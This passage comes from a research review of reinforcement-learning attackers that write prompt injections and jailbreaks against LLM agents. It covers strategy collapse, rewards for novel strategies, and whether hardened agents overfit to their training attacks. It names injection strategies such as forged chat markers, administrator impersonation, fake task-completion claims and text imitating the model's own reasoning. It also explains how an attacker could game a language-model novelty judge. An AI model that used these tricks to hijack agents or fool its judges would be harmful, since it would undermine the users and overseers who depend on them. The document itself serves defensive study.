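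Tava ended the runs partly because of the budget and partly because all three attackers had fallen below the threshold, so the final figures may look slightly more certain than they are. The decline is still hard to dismiss, because in every run retention was below the untrained level for at least 22 of the 25 test goals.

### Coverage in prompt-injection attackers

He and colleagues looked for the same problem in attackers that write prompt injections. They trained RL-Hammer and PISmith for 250 steps against two small tool-calling agents with no special defence, based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had 560 pairs of user task and attack goal. After every 25 steps, they built a new dictionary from all the successful injections so far and used it to score attacks from ChatInject, a separate method that forges the markers separating speakers in a chat model's input.

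If an attacker keeps finding strategies that ChatInject also uses, each new dictionary should explain ChatInject's attacks better than the last. On this measure, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on the Qwen agent and 0.35 on the Llama agent, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the second dictionary. PIPETTE's own attacker, which earned extra reward for strategies missing from its dictionary, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, so higher scores were possible.

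PISmith broke 69% of the training pairs on the Qwen agent and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer, but its attacks did not cover a wider range of strategies. This low coverage could help explain why agents trained on PISmith's attacks were usually less robust, although He and colleagues don't claim it was the only cause.

PISmith's score fell even though each dictionary included all the earlier injections, and therefore their strategies, which raises a doubt about the measure. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the fitting, which would leave less room for rare ones. If so, the score depends on how often an attacker used a strategy, not only on whether it used it at all.

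ChatInject also represents only one kind of attack. If an attacker discovered several strategies that ChatInject doesn't use, the score wouldn't reflect them. A flat score also doesn't prove that an attacker lost variety, because it may never have had much. The finding suggests that both attackers soon stopped adding strategies of the kind ChatInject uses.

### Whether co-training causes the collapse

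The collapse doesn't seem to require a changing defender, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as a weakness of co-training with GRPO. In their own comparison of entropy methods, all three attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. RL-Hammer and PISmith also trained against fixed agents.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested the idea directly. This follow-up study uses the same models and the same kind of jailbreaks, with three versions of the training process: ordinary co-training, an attacker trained against a frozen defender, and co-training with the attacker's learning rate cut in half. Tava ran each version only once, from a single random seed:

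| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks succeeding, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks succeeding, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed first, but by iteration 24 the co-trained attacker had narrowed almost as much. Attackers can therefore narrow without co-training, which seems, if anything, to have delayed the narrowing in this experiment.

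The delay is much less certain. The frozen and co-trained versions had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The co-trained attacker was also unusually varied at iteration 12, compared with retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same stage in Tava's three earlier co-trained runs. Using the average of all four co-trained runs reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.27. That is still large, but the comparison includes only one run with a frozen defender.

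The frozen-defender attacker might also have narrowed sooner because it was learning faster. Tava checked this by comparing checkpoints where the attackers were equally successful. When 40% to 50% of attacks worked, average retention was 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.93 with co-training. Faster learning therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, but each average covers at most four checkpoints.

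The experiment provides little evidence about co-training against a defender that improves quickly. Each of Tava's defender updates lasted about 12 optimization steps. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still worked on the co-trained defender, compared with 51% to 67% on the frozen one, so the co-trained attacker was under little pressure to change its usual approach.

In OpenAI's self-play experiments, by contrast, the defender's progress repeatedly forced the attacker to change strategy. An attacker trained this way might use only one or two strategies at any moment but many over the whole run. It would score as narrow throughout on Tava's measure. A developer who keeps every successful injection from the run would still have a varied collection, which is what matters for training an agent. Wallace and colleagues haven't published a diversity measurement that would show whether this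 happens.

### Where the narrowing begins

Tava also recorded training in detail to find which part of the process narrows the attacks. In all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than all valid attacks written at that stage. In the follow-up's three runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all valid attacks for the same requests. The success reward therefore selected a narrower set of attacks from the first iteration onward.

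Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous iteration had succeeded than if it had failed. This difference was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, so small defender updates did not remove the advantage of resembling an earlier success. The difference was just as large with the frozen defender.

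The takeover is clearest in the attacks' opening words. Tava tracked the most common four-word opening in each iteration. In the co-trained run, it accounted for 7% to 16% of training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. The GRPO advantages roughly followed the pattern in the idealized example. Over iterations 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had positive average advantages of up to +0.28, while the others were only slightly below zero. From iteration 17, the common opening's advantage was close to zero, and over the next few iterations attacks with other openings averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

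Late in that run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker was abandoning attacks that still worked about half the time. In the resampling example, a strategy with that lead would grow from half of all attacks to 85% in ten rounds.

Several other explanations fit the records poorly:

- **Sampling.** Each update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random. That sample was about as varied as the full set it came from.
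- **Large updates.** A few very large early updates might have pushed the attacker into a narrow range. But the attacker with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread.
- **Length.** Adjusting for length raised the final retention figures to 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. Longer attacks therefore explain part of the decline, and perhaps half of it in the last case.

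Counting shared phrases can miss this narrowing. Using the same records, Tava compared the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request and found that their overlap hardly changed in any run, even though embedding distance fell by almost half in two of the runs.

According to Tava, attackers narrow because some attacks succeed more often than others, and a reward for success alone makes the attacker repeat the more successful ones. The attackers in both AdvGRPO and Tava narrowed even with a KL penalty, so a penalty of the strength they used doesn't prevent the narrowing.

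The causal link is plausible but unproven. Tava didn't measure whether an update made the successful attacks more probable, or test a different reward. One indirect check gave mixed results. If the explanation is right, strategy families overrepresented among successful attacks should become more common in the next iteration. The correlation was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), but it was 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the follow-up. The weak correlations don't refute the explanation, because the families are broad and attacks can converge within them. They do count against a simple version in which whole families become more or less common depending on their success.

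It's also unclear why some attacks are judged successful more often than others. They may exploit a weakness in the defender, or the classifier that judges success may be more likely to pass them, in which case the attacker would be converging partly on the classifier's mistakes. Tava did not check the verdicts with a second judge or a human reviewer. Its results after iteration 12 are also exploratory, because it extended the runs after seeing the first results.

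### Browser injections

AdvGRPO and both of Tava's studies concern jailbreaks, and PIPETTE's agents call tools instead of operating a browser. None of the four papers measures the variety of injections written for browser agents.

The resampling argument doesn't depend on what the attacks contain, so an attacker rewarded only for hijacking a browser agent should be prone to the same narrowing. How quickly it narrows would depend on how much better its best strategy works than the others, and on whether the same strategy is best on every site. A trick that works in a long forum comment may not fit in an issue title or a banner image. An attacker that trains across many kinds of page might therefore keep using several strategies, while one that always writes into the same kind of slot would be less likely to.

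## Ways to keep an attacker's strategies varied

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to keep using its second-best strategy, even if that strategy still works 40% of the time. Developers can encourage variety by giving the attacker more varied goals, rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, or changing the agent it attacks. With most of these methods, however, the attacker can easily appear varied while repeating one strategy.

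### Varied goals and varied attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described an early approach from OpenAI, a year before the company's post on the Atlas attacker. At the time, a model that developers only prompted wrote varied attacks that rarely worked, while a model they trained by reinforcement learning found an attack that worked and then produced nearly identical copies of it.

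Beutel and colleagues first have a language model write a long list of goals, such as making the target mention winning a car or urge the user to exercise every day. For each goal, the model also writes a criterion, which becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's response. They then train the attacker on these goals, and its reward for an injection is the probability that a judge model answers yes. Another reward keeps the attacker fairly close to an example attack supplied with each goal, so that its attacks pick up the variety of the examples. The researchers used the method for jailbreaks and indirect injections, and believed it was the first automated red-teaming method for indirect injections.

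When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker often relied on a fairly small set of tactics, even though the attacks scored well on the usual measures of diversity. Varied goals don't prevent this, since the same trick may get a model to mention a car or to recommend exercise.

One approach lets the attacker make several attempts in a row. Each time, the attacker sees its earlier attempts and earns reward for an attack that succeeds and differs from them. The measure of difference focuses on style or tactics instead of subject matter. In the reported results, the approach produced effective attacks that were considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods.

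If such a reward compares each attempt only with the attacker's own recent ones, the attacker can still earn it every time by cycling through the same five tactics for every goal. Five tactics are much better than one for training an agent, but the reward would not encourage the attacker to find more.

### Rewards for different text

With RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues tried a simpler reward, which the attacker received when the injections in a group shared few word sequences or had embeddings that were far apart. According to He and colleagues' summary of the experiment in PIPETTE, the attacker earned this reward by changing letter case, rewording sentences and putting irrelevant text in front of an unchanged trick.

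Both loopholes can make similar injections look different. A program that counts shared phrases may treat a word in capitals as a different word. Embedding distance covers the whole injection, so unrelated filler moves two injections apart even if they use the same trick and teach an agent the same lesson.

PISmith's entropy bonus rewards the attacker for varying its tokens, which it can do by using synonyms without changing its strategy. As He and colleagues point out, the pressure to explore also eases once the attacker has found a strategy that works, which is when a developer needs the attacker to keep looking for others.

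### Paying for new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker earns a separate reward for strategies it hasn't used before. The reward uses the explainability score, which measures from 0 to 1 how fully a dictionary of known strategies accounts for a new injection:

coverage reward = attack success × (1 − explainability score)

Attack success is 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. Some invented scores show how the reward works:

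| Injection | Attack success | Explainability score | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar trick in new words, works | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New trick, works | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New trick, fails | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the multiplication. Without it, the attacker could earn reward by writing gibberish, which no known strategy accounts for.

PIPETTE adds the coverage reward to the usual success reward. It standardizes each reward within each group of six injections, then weights success at 1 and coverage at 0.5. (A third, smaller reward depends on the format.) Suppose that in one group the familiar trick works three times, the new trick works once and two injections fail. Before a final rescaling across the batch, the new trick's combined advantage is about +1.81, the familiar trick's is +0.56 and a failure's is −1.74. The attacker still learns to repeat the familiar trick,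 but less strongly than the new one.

Now suppose all six injections work, five with the familiar trick and one with the new one. Under plain GRPO, the attacker would learn nothing from this group. With the coverage reward, the injection using the new trick gets an advantage of about +1.12, and each of the other five gets about −0.22. The reward therefore discourages repetition most clearly on tasks the attacker has already mastered. On tasks where most injections fail, it still reinforces any success.

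### Why the dictionary must change and remember

The coverage reward is zero for the first 25 steps of training because there is no dictionary yet. Suppose the attacker spends those steps claiming that the user's task is finished. The first dictionary then contains that trick, so repeating it earns a coverage reward of only 0.1. If the attacker impersonates a site administrator instead, it earns 0.8.

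If the dictionary never changed, impersonation would keep earning 0.8 for the rest of training, and the attacker would only have switched from repeating one strategy to repeating another. He and colleagues therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps. But a dictionary built only from recent attacks would contain little besides impersonation. Claiming that the task is finished would then look new again, and the attacker could collect the reward by alternating between the two strategies. Co-trained agents can fall into the same kind of cycle when they forget old defences.

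PIPETTE avoids this by keeping the old records at each rebuild and adding successful injections that scored below 0.5. Without this threshold, hundreds of copies of a familiar trick could crowd out rarer strategies, as may have happened with PISmith. Crowding is still possible in a long run, because the dictionary has only 32 entries no matter how many records it covers.

### Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks

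The attacker kept its strategies varied without becoming less successful. It succeeded on 70.5% of the training pairs against the Qwen agent, slightly more than PISmith, and on 41.1% against the Llama agent, compared with 27.3% for PISmith.

He and colleagues also trained agents on each attacker's collection, using the same methods for all three. They then attacked the agents in 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that had played no part in training. Two of these were automated searches that could try about 250 injections per case. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks:

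| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust agent in all four rows. Each case is worth 2.5 points, so some gaps amount to only a few cases (three between PIPETTE and RL-Hammer in the first row), but it would be surprising if chance alone put PIPETTE first every time.

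It's much less clear that the coverage reward caused the result. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 training pairs at each step and wrote six injections for each pair. The other two worked on four pairs per step, with 32 or 16 injections for each. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE's attacker therefore visited each of the 560 pairs about five times on average, while the others visited each less than twice. The extra visits alone could have raised the share of pairs broken and widened the range of attacks. PIPETTE's attacker also used an entropy bonus like PISmith's, so the result may depend on the two rewards together.

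The PIPETTE paper doesn't report the obvious test, which would be to rerun its attacker with the weight on coverage set to zero. Its only ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, concerns how the agent is trained and uses the same attacks throughout. He and colleagues say that the attackers differed in dataset size and sampling, and they don't claim that low coverage was the only reason for the other agents' weakness.

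### RETA's test of the reward

The same four researchers did run such a comparison for RETA, a defence they published in June 2026 (He, Wang and colleagues, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). RETA also sets the attacker's diversity reward to one minus the explainability score. RETA and PIPETTE share authors, much of their method and their main benchmark, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

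RETA rewards the attacker for diversity even when the injection fails. It gives success a higher weight than diversity, but the weight makes no difference when every injection in a group fails. The success rewards are then all equal, so the diversity reward has the main influence on what the attacker learns. This might help the attacker abandon a strategy that has stopped working, or it might teach the attacker to write nonsense. Only injections that work can enter RETA's dictionary, so nonsense that fails could keep counting as new indefinitely.

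To test the reward, He and colleagues trained an RL-Hammer attacker against Qwen3-4B with it and without it. They divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, trained a fresh copy of the agent on each phase's injections, and attacked that copy with ChatInject, which they had kept out of training. They also scored each phase's injections against a fixed dictionary of strategies from older attacks:

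| | Explainability, first phase | Explainability, last phase | ChatInject success, first phase | ChatInject success, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity reward | 0.80 | 0.86 | 20% | 25% |
| With the diversity reward | 0.78 | 0.66 | 50% | 20% |

The reward moved the attacker away from known strategies, while the attacker without it moved towards them. But the reference dictionary was fixed, so the lower score shows only that the injections became less like the strategies in it. An attacker that repeated a single new strategy would also score low, so the test doesn't establish that the injections differed from each other.

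The benefit to the agent is uncertain too. The 30-point improvement began from a very poor first phase. ChatInject succeeded 46% of the time against the undefended model in the paper's main test, so the agent seems to have learned nothing useful from the first 50 steps of attacks. By the end, it was only five points better than its counterpart from the other run, and no better than that run's first agent. With one small model and such different starting points, the evidence is suggestive at best.

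He and colleagues got a bigger gain by replacing a training set of fixed templates with everything RETA's attacker found. The attack success rate fell from 26.0% to 4.2% for held-out templates and from 50.0% to 17.5% for an automated search. This is good evidence for using a trained attacker, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity reward, because the two training sets differed in many other ways. The reward's benefit may also have a limit, because the success rate in validation stopped improving after the third of five dictionary updates.

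### Changing the opponent

OpenAI keeps the attacker's strategies varied mainly by giving it several different models to attack. Wallace and colleagues report that in preliminary self-play runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers were also more likely to collapse when they trained alone against a fixed defender. OpenAI gives no figures for either observation, but Tava similarly found that a frozen defender didn't prevent narrowing and may have sped it up.

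More defenders help only if they have different weaknesses. Take an attacker with two strategies, A and B, and two possible pairs of defenders. The success rates are invented:

| | A against defender 1 | A against defender 2 | B against defender 1 | B against defender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar defenders | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Different defenders | 60% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

Against the similar pair, the attacker does best by using A every time, so the second defender adds nothing. Against the different pair, using only A succeeds 32.5% of the time on average, while choosing the right strategy for each defender succeeds 50%. To choose correctly, the attacker has to find out which defender it faces, which GPT-Red can do with its query tool. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend including defenders that are highly robust to different types of attack.

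An attacker can succeed under this arrangement without varying its strategies if it finds one trick that works on every defender. GPT-Red seems to have come close. OpenAI writes that text imitating the defender's own reasoning reliably works against a wide range of models. At least three of the eight GPT-Red attacks printed in the paper, where they are described as random examples, use this trick. Others pose as a build error or as instructions from a testing system, so GPT-Red has many other strategies, but it appears to use this one most often.

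OpenAI's main evidence for variety comes from an early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine frozen defenders. After training, the researchers tested attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. They report that the attacks "do not always transfer" and conclude that the attacker had learned to tailor its strategy to each defender.

This is weaker evidence of varied strategies than it may seem. An attack found against an easy defender could fail against a robust one even if both defenders drew the same strategies. A lucky attack might also fail on a second try against the same model. Most importantly, attacks that share a strategy can still depend on wording that suits one model. He and colleagues found that RL-Hammer reuses a few strategies, yet its injections often fail on other models. To show that GPT-Red's strategies were varied, OpenAI would need to classify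 the attacks on each defender by strategy and compare how often each strategy appears. OpenAI reports strong diversity from reading the attacks, but publishes no such count.

*Active Attacks* (September 2025) instead changes a single victim over time. As the attacker exploits a weakness, the developers change the victim so that the weakness no longer earns a reward, and the attacker has to look for another. Co-training can have the same effect, but only if the defender learns faster than it did in Tava's experiments.

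PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies imitates a changing victim without retraining one. He and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the attacker keeps exploring while the agent stays the same. The dictionary discourages repetition less than retraining would, because a familiar trick loses only the coverage reward and still earns the full reward for success, whereas a trick that a retrained victim has learned to resist earns almost nothing. But a retrained victim may learn to resist only the wording of a trick, in which case the attacker can earn the reward again by rephrasing it. The dictionary should recognize the rephrased version. Because the agent in PIPETTE never changes while the attacker is training, weaknesses that appear only after hardening stay hidden.

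Developers can also tell the attacker which strategy to use. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red highly controllable when they gave it a few examples or general guidance. This is an easy way to fill a known gap in a collection of attacks, but it can't supply a strategy that nobody has thought of.

### Whether a language model can judge novelty

Rewards for new strategies rely on language models to judge what is new. In PIPETTE, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters describes how an injection works, and another with 14 billion grades how well the dictionary accounts for it. The attacker learns to write whatever injections lower that grade. Wen and colleagues' attacker learned to evade a detector completely once its reward depended on doing so, and an attacker could learn to fool a novelty judge in the same way.

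Under the grading instructions, an attacker could earn a high reward by adding a small flourish to a known trick. The grader divides a strategy into parts, gives each critical part a weight of 2 and each minor part a weight of 1, and calculates the share of the total weight that the dictionary covers. Suppose an injection reuses a known trick, which counts as one critical part, and adds a flourish that the grader counts as a new minor part. The dictionary then covers two thirds of the weight. Coverage between 30% and 75% gets a grade of 2 out of 5, which becomes an explainability score of 0.25 and a coverage reward of 0.75. That is almost as much as the genuinely new trick earned in the example above. The explainability score is also low enough for the flourish to be added to the dictionary as a new strategy.

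The first model's instructions are to describe how the injection works and ignore surface wording, which should filter out plain padding. How often this works is unknown. Both models also have to read the injection, which the attacker has been trained to write so that a language model will obey it. The first model's prompt includes a warning that the text is untrusted, but many agents that attackers hijack have the same warning in their prompts.

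Shared blind spots are harder to detect than gaming. The attacker, the model that describes its strategies, the embedding model and the grader all come from the Qwen family when the target is the Qwen agent. If they all fail to distinguish two strategies, the attacker gets no reward for discovering the second one. Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen what the attacker already writes occasionally, so even a perfect judge couldn't lead it to a strategy it never tries.

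PIPETTE's design answers part of this objection. It uses AgentDojo-style checks, not the grader, to determine whether an attack worked, so an attacker that fools the grader still can't fill the collection with injections that fail. Rebuilding the dictionary also limits how long each flourish helps the attacker. The attacker would have to keep inventing new flourishes, and at some point finding a new strategy might be easier.

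The agents' results also suggest that most of the novelty wasn't padding. If it had been, agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks should have resisted unfamiliar attacks no better than agents trained on the other collections, but they did better in all four comparisons. Code scored those attacks, so a fooled grader can't explain the difference, although the extra visits to each training pair might. The higher coverage scores are weaker evidence because they come from the same kind of grader that supplied the reward. People could check the novelty directly with fairly little effort by reading a few hundred of the injections that earned the largest novelty rewards and counting how many used a really new strategy.

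## Whether agents overfit to the attacker they were trained on

An agent has overfitted to its attacker if it has learned to resist that attacker's injections but is still about as easy to hijack by other means as it was before training. For example, a developer might train an agent on thousands of planted emails, each claiming that the user's task is already finished. The attacker's success rate falls to almost nothing whether the agent learns to check that claim or only to distrust similar emails. In either case, a message that impersonates a site administrator may still work.

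A higher success rate for unfamiliar attacks doesn't prove overfitting, because those attacks may simply be stronger. It's more informative to compare how far training reduced each rate. These numbers are invented:

| | Success before training | Success after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 30% | 24% | 20% |

Training stopped only one in five of the unfamiliar attacks that used to work, though a success rate of 24% may look tolerable beside the original 60%.

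### Five tests of increasing difficulty

Held-out attacks can differ from the training attacks in small ways or large ones, so "held out" covers tests of very different difficulty:

| Test | What the agent has not met before | Example for the agent above |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The text of the injection | Another email claiming that the task is finished |
| New strategy | The way the injection overrides the user's request | An email that impersonates an administrator |
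| New task or site | The work and its surroundings | The same claim in a calendar invitation |
| Another attacker | The person or program writing the injections | Attacks from human testers or a different model |
| Attacker trained afresh | An attacker that has learned from the hardened agent's own mistakes | A new model trained by reinforcement learning against the finished agent |

The order is only rough, because many tests change several things at once and another attacker may rely on the same strategies as the old one. It also matters whether an attacker replays stored injections or revises them after seeing what the hardened agent does. He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" to mean either that the attacker knows about the defence or that it keeps refining the attack by interacting with the target.

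An attacker newly trained against the hardened agent should be the hardest test, because it searches for whatever weaknesses the agent still has, including any that training created. But a weak attacker can miss them. CoER's finished agent resisted one of its own attackers even after that attacker had trained further against it, but GPT-5.4 hijacked the same agent far more often.

### The case for collecting more attacks

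A vendor may advertise that its agent faced thousands of successful attacks during testing. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered. The count is reassuring only if a longer argument holds:

1. An attacker that breaks more training tasks collects more successful injections.
2. A larger collection covers more of the agent's weaknesses.
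3. Training on an injection removes the weakness it exploited, and not just the agent's response to that wording.
4. Later attackers depend on the weaknesses that training removed.
5. The agent trained on the larger collection is therefore harder to hijack.

The first premise is nearly true by arithmetic, though an attacker can also build a large collection of injections by breaking a few tasks repeatedly. The second premise fails if the attacker has narrowed to a few strategies, since thousands of injections may then exploit the same weakness.

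The third depends on both the attacks and how the developer trains the agent. An agent can learn to recognize phrases, and a short training run may use only part of the collection. The fourth is the hardest to check before release, because an attacker trained against the original agent can't reveal weaknesses that only the hardened agent has.

### The larger collection that didn't help

In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues first study this argument by comparing agents trained on RL-Hammer's collection with agents trained on PISmith's. The training tasks covered shopping, software repositories and daily life.

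The agents had not seen the 40 AgentDojo test cases before, but these cases share email, calendar, banking and file tools with the training tasks, and some attack goals are similar. Of the three unfamiliar attacks, ChatInject replays stored text, while the other two are searches that revise their injections for each case. In the first search, a language model rewrites each attempt in several ways and drops the weak versions. The second keeps a varied population of injections and generates new ones from it.

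The table counts hijackings under whichever of the three attacks did best:

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | |
| Training pairs broken | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | |
| Training pairs broken | 25.18% | 27.32% |
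| Injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith broke more training pairs and collected more injections on both models, but the agent trained on its injections was weaker in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B trained by imitation, where PISmith's agent did better by one case.

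The gap of 20 percentage points after reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B is the striking result, but 40 cases are too few to pin it down. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.275 × 0.725 / 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 / 40) ≈ 0.106

The gap is therefore slightly under two standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +41 points. That interval treats the samples as independent, but both agents faced the same 40 cases. If PISmith's agent failed all 11 cases that RL-Hammer's agent failed, the two differed on only eight cases, and PISmith's agent failed all eight. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the agents had no failures in common, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time. The published rates don't show how much the failures overlapped, and neither calculation allows for differences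 between training runs.

The other three gaps amount to one or two cases each. Over all four comparisons, attackers hijacked PISmith's agents 43 times in 160 and RL-Hammer's 33 times, and eight of those ten extra hijackings came from the one large gap. This evidence better supports the claim that breaking twice as many training tasks brought no visible improvement than Help Net Security's subheading, which said that the bigger pile lost. Even the weaker claim counts against judging a red-teaming system by its success rate.

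The rates are also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed on ordinary tasks. Running both searches on all 420 of the paper's AgentDojo cases would have taken up to 209,160 runs for each agent, so He and colleagues picked cases where simple stored attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B. They gave priority to cases where the agent had also finished the user's task. They describe the result as a stress test on known weak spots.

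It isn't clear that reinforcement learning helped Llama much. The population-based search hijacked the untrained agent in 7 of the same 40 cases, fewer than the 10 and 11 worst-case hijackings after training on the two collections. ChatInject, by far the strongest stored attack against untrained Llama, may explain the higher numbers, but neither collection made the agent robust.

### Which premise failed

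PISmith collected more injections, so the study supports the opening premise. He and colleagues mainly blame the second, and their measurements of strategy coverage suggest that PISmith's extra injections added few new strategies. But their results also count against the third. On Qwen3-4B, attackers hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's collection in 19 cases after reinforcement learning and only 5 after imitation. The collection was the same both times, and this gap of 35 points is much too large to put down to the small number of cases. (Imitation also cost the agent more of its ordinary ability, and an agent that often gives up is harder to hijack.)

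The size of a collection may also matter less than it seems because the agent may not train on all of it. PIPETTE's reinforcement learning runs for 200 steps of 12 tasks each, and a quarter of the tasks are clean, so the agent sees about 1,800 attacked tasks. If the opening study used the same settings, the agent saw fewer injections than either attacker had collected on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's extra 2,850 injections could then affect which injections the agent saw, but not how many.

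A better test would draw equal numbers of injections from each collection and train several agents on each sample. If the agents trained on PISmith's injections were still weaker, those injections would be less useful on average. If the difference disappeared, the weaker result probably came from chance or from how training used the collection.

### Replayed attacks and attacks that adapt

Researchers had reason to distrust tests with stored attacks well before PIPETTE. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Shi, Lin and colleagues published *Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections* the same year. He and colleagues cite that paper and OpenAI's Atlas post as examples of developers combining automated red-teaming with adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues place the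 Gemini work among earlier systems that prompted an attacker or trained one on narrow goals in few environments. GPT-Red later used far more environments and computing power. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr co-wrote the Gemini paper and also worked on GPT-Red.

PIPETTE's population-based search comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*. He and colleagues used it to compare their full defence with two other trained defences, each on the model its developers had released. The middle column below averages five stored attacks that PIPETTE had not trained on, over 420 AgentDojo cases each. The last column gives the search's success rate on the 40 weak spots:

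| Model and defence | Stored attacks | Search on 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

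SecOPD and PIPETTE each cut the success rate of stored attacks on Qwen3.6-27B by 97%. Against the search, SecOPD cut the success rate by 57% and PIPETTE by 93%. A developer who tested only with stored attacks would not have seen this difference.

The two columns use different attackers, but the search also gets up to 248 attempts per case, and its cases are harder. Comparing reductions partly accounts for these differences, since the undefended model faced the same conditions. The Llama numbers are too small to show much, since Meta-SecAlign's reduction from 17.5% to 12.5% is a difference of two cases.

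Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it on templates and hand-designed injections, so its weakness against the search is consistent with overfitting to a fixed set of attacks. PIPETTE did better, but its varied attacks may not be the reason, because its training method also differs. The search could also have been stronger. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections from prompts that contained nothing about PIPETTE, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break more cases.

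### GPT-5.6 and the attacks held out from it

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are much more encouraging than PIPETTE's opening study, and they concern a production model trained on attacks from a far stronger attacker. GPT-Red supplied training attacks for GPT-5.6, so the important detail in each test is whether it also wrote the test attacks:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | What was new | Source of the test attacks |
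|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks | Part of a 50–89% range of attacks resisted | Wording, and greater strength | GPT-Red |
| Held-out datasets, and all agentic coding | Part of the same range | Tasks | Apparently GPT-Red |
| OpenAI's copy of the 2025 competition | Under 4% of attacks succeeded | Tasks, with an attacker that could revise | GPT-Red |
| Stored human attacks from that competition | 100% resisted | Tasks and attacker | People |
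| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 95.9% resisted, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Wording | An attacker that specialized in this strategy |

For the first test, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This is more demanding than a random split because the test attacks are harder than the training attacks, but both halves come from the same attacker and probably share most of its strategies.

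For the second, Wallace and colleagues held out one dataset from each kind of work, such as web search or function calling, and left agentic coding out of this training. These are good tests of whether resistance carries over to new tasks. At its lowest, GPT-5.6 resisted only slightly more than half of the attacks. They consider that high for such difficult tests, and note that ambiguous cases and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. They don't estimate how many of the failures those errors explain.

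In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly, with its usual query tool. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 onward. The result is impressive because GPT-Red could revise its attacks and had not trained on these scenarios. But overfitting to GPT-Red would produce the same result, because an agent that had learned to recognize patterns in one attacker's prompts would also do very well against that attacker on new tasks.

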